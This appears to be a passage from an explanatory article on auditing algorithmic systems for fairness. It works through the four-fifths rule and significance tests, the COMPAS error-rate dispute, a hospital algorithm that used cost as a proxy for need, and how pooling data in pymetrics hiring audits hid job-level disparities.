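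Lam and colleagues prefer a version in which the company tests its own tool and the auditor checks the work, much as an accountant checks accounts that the client has prepared. This is cheaper when a company has many algorithms. They also argue that auditors who ran the tests themselves would struggle to judge their own work impartially. But the company has more influence over what the auditor sees. Raji and colleagues cite a study of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, whose audits missed several major violations. According to the study, this was partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand.

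In an audit of the same hiring tool, the auditor would first use interviews or a questionnaire to learn how the games, the model and the employer's staff work together. The vendor would then submit evidence for each criterion, and could reuse documents from an internal audit, such as the SMACTR risk chart. The auditor would form a first opinion on each criterion and then verify the evidence, for example by reading official logs or watching the vendor's staff repeat a calculation.

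Suppose that the tool recommended 300 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women. The selection rate, which is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, is 60% for men and 45% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75, which is below the 0.8 of the four-fifths rule. The criteria also require a test of statistical significance. In samples of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 percentage points, and the actual gap of 15 points is nearly five times as large. Part of the auditor's record might look like this:

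| Criterion | Vendor's evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Define the favourable outcome and justify the definition | A memo explaining why a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" | Met |
| Disclose the impact ratios, and justify any below 0.8 | A ratio of 0.75 for women, and an analysis of the games responsible | Met |
| Calculate the statistical significance of the difference | A test showing that chance is a very unlikely explanation | Met |
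| Show that whoever is responsible for bias has carried out the defined duties | The charter of a committee, but no record of any meeting | Not met |
| Have a risk assessment less than a year old | A SMACTR risk chart from eight months ago | Met |

A system must satisfy all the criteria to comply, so this tool would fail because of the committee. The gap between men and women would not make it fail, because the criteria require the vendor to disclose and justify a low impact ratio but not to raise it. With some minutes from the committee, the tool might have passed despite the gap. Lam and colleagues attribute this kind of weakness to the law, which requires companies to publish ratios but not to reduce the disparities.

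The auditor then publishes a report that states whether the tool met each criterion and gives the overall outcome and a formal opinion. The vendor may read it before publication, but only to correct factual errors or important omissions. A certificate records the result. Readers may still find the result hard to interpret, because algorithm auditors have no widely accepted set of opinions with defined meanings. Financial auditors have four types of opinion, and EU rules on auditing very large online platforms define three outcomes: positive, positive with comments, and negative.

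Some of the criteria are also too vague to produce the unambiguous opinions that Lam and colleagues demand. One requires the vendor to have assessed its risks "in a sufficiently rigorous manner", and two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether it had. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that almost nothing prevents an auditor from making an audit easy to pass in order to win clients. An auditor who interprets such criteria leniently may therefore get more business.

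### A written standard and five audits

Jin and colleagues studied what the loose wording of ASB 018 allows. This standard, published in 2020, already matters in court. It sets out how US forensic laboratories should test probabilistic genotyping software, which compares DNA samples. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA results if a suspect contributed to a crime-scene sample, divided by their probability if only other people did. A ratio of 1,000 means that the results are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 cases.

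Before using such software in criminal cases, a laboratory has to test it on samples whose contributors it knows. The main purpose is to find out which kinds of sample the software handles reliably, since a mixture of five people's DNA is much harder to analyse than one person's. Federal courts have excluded results from samples outside the range a laboratory had tested. In another case, the court treated the software's compliance with standards, including those from the body that issued ASB 018, as a reason to admit the evidence.

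Jin and colleagues found five public reports of such tests, all on STRmix, from four laboratories. They listed everything that the standard says a laboratory "shall" do and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. Where the wording was ambiguous, they chose the most permissive reading. For example, the standard calls for "sufficient studies", and they accepted a test on as few as two samples. Under this reading of the standard, all five reports complied.

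The researchers then labelled passages of the standard and its factsheet by theme to work out what an audit should achieve at each of five stages. They labelled the reports in the same way to find practices that fell short, then returned to the standard to identify the wording that had permitted them.

"Compliant" therefore means only that someone could read a report as complying. The Maryland State Police report is the only one that claims to follow ASB 018. Three of the others are older than the standard, and the fourth, from New York, doesn't mention it. Reports written before the standard could satisfy it, which is not reassuring because it suggests that laboratories did not have to improve their methods.

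The problems began with the audits' scope. The standard defines the system as software, or software and hardware, which leaves out the analyst who estimates the number of contributors. It requires accuracy tests and an evaluation of users' inputs in separate clauses, so a laboratory can do both without measuring how users' mistakes affect accuracy. The Maryland and Palm Beach reports used the true number of contributors instead of an analyst's estimate. New York's 2021 report used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples.

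At the second stage, a laboratory should state what performance it would accept. The standard mentions "predetermined specifications" in a definition but never requires a laboratory to write any. It requires only that the tests "address" accuracy and related measures. In Maryland, the software wrongly pointed away from true contributors in up to 16% of comparisons and wrongly implicated other people in up to 1.3%. The report concluded that the software had performed as expected, although it had never stated what error rates would be acceptable.

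The third stage is testing. The standard doesn't specify how many samples are sufficient or require laboratories to justify the number they choose. Maryland used one four-person sample to check whether repeated runs gave similar answers, while New York used eight samples of varying complexity in 2021. All five laboratory reports measured accuracy only on samples containing one person's DNA, which are among the easiest to analyse, even though simple two-person mixtures are also suitable under the standard.

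After the tests, a laboratory should decide which results are unacceptable and restrict its use of the software accordingly. None of the five reports did this for any type of DNA sample. An earlier New York report described false positives as "not a failure of STRmix". The 2021 report said a trained analyst would notice certain odd results and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. The standard says audits determine "limitations" but does not define the word or require a laboratory to list any.

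The last stage is communication. The reports often described test samples vaguely, such as having "varying" proportions of DNA from each person, and omitted data that an outsider would need to check the conclusions. The standard uses "shall" for laboratories' duty to document their tests, but the weaker phrase "it is incumbent upon" for the needs of outside reviewers.

Five reports cannot show how US laboratories usually test this software. Because 91 US laboratories use STRmix, Jin and colleagues expect roughly a hundred reports to exist, and the five they found came from a voluntary repository. The reports also resemble one another, partly because the developers of STRmix provide a template. An official assessor might read the standard more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the five researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software, which gives them unusual knowledge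 of it but also a professional stake in the dispute. Forensic science also has its own courts, customs and standards bodies, so the findings may not apply to hiring or welfare. Even so, a few examples are enough to establish that the wording of ASB 018 allows weak audits.

Jin and colleagues advise standards writers to spell out what an audit should achieve, then consider the least someone could do to satisfy each requirement. A standard should specify who must do each task, the minimum work it involves and which steps must come first. For example, ASB 018 requires test samples that represent a laboratory's casework but doesn't require the laboratory to state what its casework includes.

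Such detail need not make audits as narrow as O'Neil feared. A standard can let each laboratory choose its own acceptable error rate, as long as the laboratory states the rate in a way that tests could contradict. Jin and colleagues also want people who won't use the standard to help write it, because laboratories tend to want flexibility, while defence lawyers have good reason to demand thorough documentation and tests that might expose a fault.

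## How is unfairness measured?

An auditor testing a system for unfairness must choose which numbers to compare, because the same system can pass on one measure and fail on another with the same data. US employment guidelines call for comparing how often members of each group are selected. Researchers who study courts and hospitals more often compare the system's error rates for each group, or how likely the predicted outcome is for members of each group who have the same score.

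### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The impact ratio compares a group's selection rate, the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, with the highest rate:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies have used since 1978 to judge hiring tests. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of adverse impact, a disparity that calls for scrutiny. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, while a ratio above 0.8 may count if the gap is both statistically and practically significant. An employer whose test has an adverse impact can still defend it by showing that it is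 job-related and consistent with business necessity.

The usual check of statistical significance is the two-sample z-test, which Bommasani and colleagues applied to the pymetrics hiring models. It takes two steps:

p̂ = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) ÷ (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p̂ × (1 − p̂) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p̂ is their combined selection rate. The denominator of z is the gap in selection rates that chance would typically produce if both groups were equally likely to be selected. In that case, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. Bommasani and colleagues count a disparity as adverse impact only if the impact ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

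The imaginary hiring tool recommended 300 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, an impact ratio of 0.75. It recommended 525 of all 1,000 applicants, so p̂ is 0.525 and the denominator is √(0.525 × 0.475 × 0.004), or about 0.0316. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by 0.0316 gives a z of 4.75. The tool therefore has an adverse impact on women by both tests.

### How sample size affects the result

The two tests can disagree, as they do for the smallest and the largest of these three imaginary employers:

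| Men recommended | Women recommended | Impact ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 (60%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.75 | 0.95 | Fails | No |
| 300 of 500 (60%) | 225 of 500 (45%) | 0.75 | 4.75 | Fails | Yes |
| 3,000 of 5,000 (60%) | 2,700 of 5,000 (54%) | 0.90 | 6.06 | Passes | Yes |

The smallest employer would have passed the four-fifths rule if its tool had recommended one more woman, since 10 ÷ 12 is 0.83. Ratios in samples this small mostly reflect chance. An employer that tossed a fair coin for each of 20 men and 20 women would break the rule about 46% of the time. With 500 of each, it would do so less than once in a thousand times. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) also found, in several simulations, that the rule often flagged groups that did not really differ.

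The largest employer satisfies the rule, but 300 more women would have been recommended if women had been recommended at the same rate as men. A gap with a z-score of 6 is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. Someone still has to judge whether 6 percentage points matter in practice. The z-test can't show this, because even a trivial difference is statistically significant in a large enough sample.

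The impact ratio can also hide a large disparity when a tool accepts nearly everyone. If a tool accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity, but the tool rejects women five times as often as men.

Bommasani and colleagues test each position separately because the US guidelines define discrimination job by job. However, an auditor who runs 100 tests at the 5% significance level on jobs where the groups have equal prospects will get about five significant results by chance. The paper therefore also reports results with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged jobs.

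The guidelines may soon lose some of their official standing because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, wants to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the EEOC had sent the proposal to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the government's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the commission had not yet issued a final rule. The EEOC says withdrawal would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

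### Error rates and the meaning of a score

Selection rates don't measure whether the decisions were right. An employer could equalise them by choosing the best male applicants and picking women at random, which would be bad for the most capable women. Several other measures compare a system's predictions with what later happened.

Three measures are easiest to explain with a tool that labels defendants "higher risk" or "low risk". The false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labelled higher risk. The false-negative rate is the share of reoffenders whom it labelled low risk. Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of people labelled higher risk who did reoffend. The first two rates are calculated among people with the same outcome, while precision is calculated among people with the same label.

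| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates (statistical parity) | The share of people who get the favourable outcome | Groups that might otherwise get fewer opportunities |
| Equal false-positive rates | The share of non-reoffenders labelled higher risk | People who would suffer for crimes they were not going to commit |
| Equal false-negative rates | The share of reoffenders labelled low risk | Reoffenders in a group that would otherwise get less undeserved leniency, and the victims of crimes the tool fails to predict |
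| Equal precision (predictive parity) | The share of people labelled higher risk who reoffend | Judges who rely on the label, and groups whose risk it would otherwise exaggerate |

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The errors also have the opposite meaning in hiring from the one they have in crime prediction. If "positive" means that the tool recommends an applicant, a false negative is a good applicant it turned away, and equal false-negative rates protect capable people from unjust rejection.

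Calibration is related to equal precision but stricter, because it requires each score to imply the same risk in every group. Even a calibrated tool can lack equal precision. Suppose that 50% of people who score 5 reoffend, and 90% of those who score 9, whatever their race. If the tool labels both scores "higher risk", the label will be right more often in a group where most of the labelled people scored 9 than in one where most scored 5.

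### The dispute over COMPAS

These distinctions became widely known through the argument over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts and made by Northpointe, later part of Equivant. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the news organisation tested the score in Broward County, Florida, where officials used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It matched these people to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years for anything other than traffic tickets, some minor local offences or missed court hearings.

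COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica treated medium and high scores, from 5 upwards, as "higher risk", since the company's own guide said that these drew more interest from supervising agencies. For defendants with two years of records, the results were as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, labelled higher risk | 805 | 349 |
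| Reoffended, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, labelled higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have been labeled low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black defendants. It also estimated that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with similar criminal histories and the same later record of reoffending.

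Northpointe, now Equivant, reanalysed ProPublica's data. Its *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias and relies on two other measures. The first is predictive parity, on which the gap between 63% and 59% is small. The second, which the company calls accuracy equity, is whether the score is about equally good at telling reoffenders from other people in both groups. ProPublica's own figures support the claim of accuracy equity, since the score correctly ranked the risk of two white defendants 62.5% of the time and of two black defendants 62.3% of the time. Northpointe said the unequal error rates were a natural consequence of applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores.

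ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete. A judge wants to know how far to trust the label, and it was about equally reliable for both races. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the risk of getting the label anyway, which was much higher for black defendants. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that the score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

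The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. ProPublica mixed them up in its own reply when it said that 45% of "higher risk" black defendants were misclassified. The tool labelled as higher risk 45% of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend. Of the 2,174 black defendants it labelled higher risk, 37% did not reoffend.

ProPublica had also made a mistake in building its dataset. It removed non-reoffenders who lacked two full years of records but didn't apply the same cutoff to reoffenders, so it counted too many of them. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) puts the correct reoffending rate at 36.2%, compared with 45.1% in the original data. The correction substantially changes the precision of the label, which the company used in its defence, but hardly affects the false-positive and false-negative rates behind ProPublica's accusation.

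### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova proved that a score with equal precision usually can't have equal error rates as well. Her proof rests on an identity that holds for any group and any two-way label:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and p is the group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend.

The identity follows from counting people. In a group of N defendants, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) of them higher risk. PPV is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, so for every correct one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives the formula for the false positive rate.

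Suppose the tool has a precision of 0.6 and a false-negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates of reoffending are 0.5 and 0.2. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool correctly labels 300 of them as likely to do so. Since these 300 are 60% of everyone with the label, another 200 people are wrongly labelled, or 40% of the 500 who did not reoffend. In the second group, the tool correctly labels 120 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly labels 80 other people, or 10% of the 800 who did not reoffend. Someone who did not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labelled in the first group as in the second, although the label is correct 60% of the time in both.

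Base rates also differed in ProPublica's data from Broward County, at 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the tool had had the same precision and false-negative rate for white defendants as it had for black defendants, the identity gives a false-positive rate of 27% for white defendants, compared with 45% for black defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

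The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the tool never wrongly labels anyone. Otherwise, neither a better algorithm nor a different cutoff can remove it. Some critics thought ProPublica should have counted only the highest scores as higher risk, but ProPublica found that black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled higher risk. A court could equalise the false-positive rates by setting a higher cutoff for black defendants, but two people with the same score would then get different labels because of their race. Chouldechova notes that other researchers independently reached closely related results at about the same time, including Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, who proved one for calibrated scores.

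The identity explains why the error rates differ, but it doesn't justify the base rates. Arrests are an imperfect record of crime. If the police are more likely to arrest a black person than a white person for the same offence, the difference in base rates partly reflects policing, and so does the apparent precision of the score. ProPublica cites Canadian researchers who raised a similar possibility about another risk score. No comparison of labels with arrests can detect this problem, because every measure in the dispute is calculated as if arrest records were accurate.

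### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

A hospital can check its records more easily than a court can, because doctors measure illness in several ways. In a 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's healthcare costs for the following year.

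The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At each score, they compared the two groups' later costs and how ill the patients were, measured mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. Costs were similar, so the algorithm predicted them about equally well for both races, but black patients were sicker. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, they had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The health system had spent less on black patients than on equally sick white patients, and the algorithm had learned to predict the same disparity.

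Removing this disparity would have raised the share of black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers simulated this by replacing relatively healthy white patients above the cutoff with sicker black patients below it. They also trained new models on different targets. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost and 27% when it predicted chronic conditions. The choice of target therefore made a large difference, though a smaller one than the simulation might suggest.

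The researchers then approached the developer, which confirmed the disparity in its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. Together they replaced the target with one that combined predicted cost and predicted health. This reduced the excess of chronic conditions among black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, by 84%. The test used existing data, so it did not show how many patients later received better care.

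### Can an audit question a system's aim?

*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, an opinion article by Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), uses the hospital study as its main example. They argue that audits often begin too late, after an institution has chosen what its system should predict. An auditor who accepts cost as the target could find the algorithm accurate for both races and "certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this bias laundering, in which a political choice becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with the authority of an audit. They don't accuse auditors of doing this on purpose.

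Their criticism is right about audits that do not examine the choice of target, including most comparisons of selection or error rates. The pymetrics models, for example, identified applicants who resembled an employer's current staff. Even with a perfect impact ratio, an auditor would not know whether resembling those staff makes someone good at the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance.

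But an audit can include the aim. Obermeyer and co-authors were outsiders who examined a product already in use, and they discovered the fault by testing its target against another measure of need. Ragnedda and Ruiu accept that audits can do this, since they want every audit of an important system to answer four questions:

1. Who chose the objective, which alternatives did they consider, and why does the chosen measure represent the real goal?
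2. Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and can the institution change supplier?
3. Who benefits and who bears the errors, including costs such as delays and appeals that the system shifts onto applicants or patients?
4. Can affected people get information, challenge a decision, reach a responsible human and obtain a timely remedy?

They claim that the first question would have prevented anyone from treating the difference between cost and need as a minor modelling choice. This seems optimistic, because the developer could have truthfully answered that sick people tend to be expensive and that hospitals have good data on cost. The evidence against the algorithm came from comparing illness in black and white patients with the same score. A stronger criterion would require this kind of comparison whenever a system predicts a substitute for its real goal. The auditor would have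 to test whether the substitute relates to the goal in the same way for each group.

That test needs a second measure, and sometimes none exists. Hospitals record illnesses as well as bills, but no court has a complete record of who committed crimes without being caught. Auditors also cannot determine from data whether a system's aim is legitimate. They can show that a welfare office's software directs fraud investigations mainly at single mothers, but politicians and voters must decide whether the office should run such a programme. A contractor who arrives after an agency has bought the system will find it hard to reopen the decision. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want affected communities to influence a system's objectives before launch, and propose adding their questions to existing impact assessments and purchasing reviews.

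### Combined groups

Whatever measure an auditor chooses, she must also decide which groups to compare. Separate comparisons by race and by sex can miss a disparity that affects people of a particular race and sex. Suppose that a tool assesses 100 people in each of four groups:

| | Men recommended | Women recommended | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 50% |
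| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0 for race alone and for sex alone, but for black women it is 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43. That difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Real combined groups are often much smaller than these. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) warns that fixed thresholds such as 0.8 produce false alarms in small groups and miss real disparities in large ones. In a z-test, if a tool selects about half of all applicants, the gap between two groups of 20 must reach about 31 percentage points before z is 1.96, while a gap of about 6 points is enough between two groups of 500.

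Ferrara proposes a test that adapts to group size. It uses a standard large-sample test when a group has enough data and otherwise uses Bayesian inference, which expresses the remaining uncertainty as probabilities. The method also gives the smallest disparity the data could reveal for each group. Groups below a certain size fall into what Ferrara calls the "no-power zone", where the test would miss even a serious disparity. Auditors should report this clearly, because readers can easily mistake "no significant difference" for evidence of equal treatment.

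New York City's cruder solution is to let auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, object that this excludes some of the people most vulnerable to bias. The problem gets worse when an audit divides people by both race and sex. In the census figures they cite, people of two or more races are about 3.4% of the city's population, which is above the threshold, but the women among them are 1.8% and the men 1.6%, so such an audit could leave out both groups.

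Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to drop the 2% rule. But if auditors then published only a ratio for every tiny group, many of the alarms would be due to chance, as with the coin tosses. Adding the number of applicants and the range of plausible ratios would keep these groups visible while showing how uncertain the results are. A fixed percentage is also a poor way to decide which groups are too small, since 2% of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people, enough for a useful comparison.

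### Choosing a measure

The available data often rule out some measures. An employer never learns how rejected applicants would have performed, so it can't calculate how many good ones its software turned away. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit company Eticas, acknowledge that the impact ratio is attractive because it doesn't require this information. They still consider it misleading on its own, since equal ratios don't show that a model judged anyone's qualifications correctly. The ratio also covers only one step in a process that continues with interviews and job offers. Their argument is sound, though Eticas has a commercial interest in it because the company sells a more extensive audit than the one New York requires.

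Where outcomes are available, the consequences of a label are a good guide to which error rates to compare. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum penalty to everyone labelled high-risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups is the difference in their false-positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. With ProPublica's rates and penalties of zero and 12 months, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend, on average, about two and a half months longer in custody than their white counterparts. This is a strong reason to compare false-positive rates when a label leads to detention. If the label led to a place in a drug treatment programme instead, false negatives would deserve more attention, because the most harm would fall on people who needed help and were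 not labelled.

Society may also consider one error much worse than the other. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender costs 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly labelling someone high-risk. Such estimates favour a low cutoff, which labels more people who would not reoffend as high-risk. An auditor can report how many people each cutoff would affect, but someone with public authority should decide how much harm to the wrongly labelled is acceptable.

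Recent research also tests for unfairness that overall rates may not show. Ferrara describes a method that compares people with similar task-relevant features, such as education and experience, and tests whether their ranking still depends on race or sex. Another method examines the reasons for a model's decisions. A model might favour women for one trait and penalise them for another, with the two effects cancelling out to give equal selection rates. To detect this, an auditor calculates how much each feature contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's sex from these contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats men and women differently.

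Both methods can reveal things that an impact ratio hides, but the result of comparing similar people depends heavily on which features the auditor accepts as relevant. In the hospital study, past medical spending might have seemed a reasonable feature, but comparing black and white patients only when their past spending was the same could have hidden much of the disparity that the researchers found.

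## Why did earlier analyses of one hiring vendor miss a disparity?

After choosing a measure and the groups to compare, an auditor must choose which decisions to count together. That choice made a large difference for pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring tests. Auditors examined its software in 2020 and said it had passed, and the company's own researchers later reported average impact ratios well above 0.8. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed the recommendations separately for each position and found adverse impact on black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could test.

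### The audit that pymetrics paid for

*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 audit by a team from Northeastern University. The company promised clients that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, and the auditors examined whether the way it built models ensured this.

To test its models, pymetrics set aside game results that it did not use for training. These came from a "bias group", which typically contained more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race or sex, with equal shares from each protected group. A data scientist ran every new model on this group. If any protected group's impact ratio was below 0.8, company policy was to find a different model or release none.

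The auditors asked five questions:

1. Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Did the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying false or distorted data?
4. Could an employee release a biased model, by mistake or on purpose?
5. Did the way pymetrics prepared its data, especially how it filled in missing game results, make the test misleading?

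The code was correct, and the models did not use race or sex. When the auditors supplied distorted data about a client's employees, the software either flagged the biased models or corrected them. The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without running the test. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection. Some racial groups had more missing game results than others, but filling in those results by other methods barely changed the impact ratios.

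Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", subject to several limits. They read the code for seven completed models, when the company had more than 600 active client projects, and had the full data for only one of them. They had agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combined groups such as black women.

Most importantly, the earlier analyses did not cover what happened to real applicants. A model could satisfy the rule on the bias group but break it among the people who applied for a particular job, if those people played the games differently. The auditors recognised this risk. The company told them that it retested released models on actual applicants and replaced any that failed, but the auditors did not audit the retests.

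The contract gave the auditors considerable protection. Pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors personally, and paid in full before it saw the findings. The auditors kept their tests secret from the company while they worked and had the final say over what they wrote. They could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix a problem. Only source code, data and internal manuals were confidential, and the team put the contract and budget online. According to the paper, its co-authors from pymetrics did not write or alter the audit's methods or results.

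These terms made it hard for pymetrics to buy a favourable answer. They did much less to limit its influence over the questions, which it had chosen with the auditors. Kun presents the audit as an example of accountability, which seems fair for the promise the audit covered. But an employer who read only that pymetrics had "passed" might have thought that someone had checked how the employer's own applicants fared.

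### The company's own averages

The company had long combined customers' data in its fairness tests. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), the company compared the scores of workers and candidates from several customers by age, sex and ethnicity.

Researchers at pymetrics later studied how 60 of its models, built for 26 employers in 2019 and 2020, had screened about 400,000 real candidates. Compared with white candidates, the average impact ratio was 0.93 for black candidates and 0.97 for Hispanic candidates. The ratios for black candidates had a standard deviation of 0.10, so some models may well have had ratios below 0.8. The researchers reported averages for all the models and for each type of job, and an employer could not tell from these whether its own model's ratio was below 0.8.

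Sarah Bana, one of the researchers behind the 2026 study, told HR Dive that pymetrics had previously published aggregated audits to show that its tools had no measurable bias. General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, also blames aggregation for what earlier audits missed. Aggregation explains why the company's study missed the disparity, but not why the 2021 audit did, because Wilson and colleagues did not examine the outcomes of real applicants in that audit. The project page by Bommasani and colleagues nevertheless links to the 2021 audit as an example of the aggregation problem.

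### An analysis the company could not veto

Bommasani and colleagues obtained their data from pymetrics under an agreement reproduced in their paper. The company could review a manuscript for 30 days before publication and remove confidential information, and it could delay publication by up to another 30 days to file a patent. It could not edit or veto the findings. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, but the researchers would keep the right to publish.

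The agreement also makes the researchers' work hard to check. They could not share the data without permission and had to delete it within 24 hours of the agreement ending, so anyone who wants to repeat the analysis needs the company's cooperation.

The data covered about 3.4 million people, who submitted 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between 2018 and 2022. When the researchers pooled everything, the tool passed the four-fifths rule, as it had in the company's analysis. They then tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race:

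| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate (white applicants: 58.3%) | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Positions with adverse impact after correction for multiple tests | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to the positions left after correction | 25.87% | 14.74% |
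| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

After the same correction, only six positions showed adverse impact on Hispanic applicants and four on white applicants. Asian applicants had the largest shortfall in absolute terms because they submitted about five times as many applications as black applicants. As a share of applications, the shortfall was larger for black applicants, at 7.5% compared with 3.7% for Asian applicants.

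Bommasani and colleagues also examined the combined groups that the 2021 auditors had agreed to leave out. About half of the black women in the data had applied to at least one position with adverse impact on black women.

### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose that a vendor screens applicants from groups X and Y for two jobs:

| | Group X recommended | Group Y recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
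| Job A | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 0.60 for X |
| Job B | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 270 of 400 (67.5%) | 130 of 200 (65%) | 0.96 for Y |

Job A clearly fails the four-fifths rule, and the gap is statistically significant (z = 2.9). Yet group X does slightly better than group Y in the pooled figures, because three-quarters of X's applications went to job B, where the model recommends most people, compared with half of Y's. The pooled rates therefore partly reflect which jobs people applied for.

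Pooling would hide the problem even if both groups had applied to the two jobs in the same proportions. If 100 members of X had applied for each job, the model would have recommended 110 of the 200, or 55%. Dividing this by Y's 65% gives 0.85, which still passes. The ratio is this high because equal treatment in job B dilutes the disparity in job A.

Dilution can explain much of why the pooled pymetrics data did not break the four-fifths rule. At the 82 positions with adverse impact, black applicants would have needed about 29 more recommendations per 100 applications to match the highest rate. But about three-quarters of their applications went to other positions, so averaged over all their applications, the shortfall was only about 7 per 100. The pooled figures would have broken the rule only if the gap between black and white applicants had reached nearly 12 percentage points.

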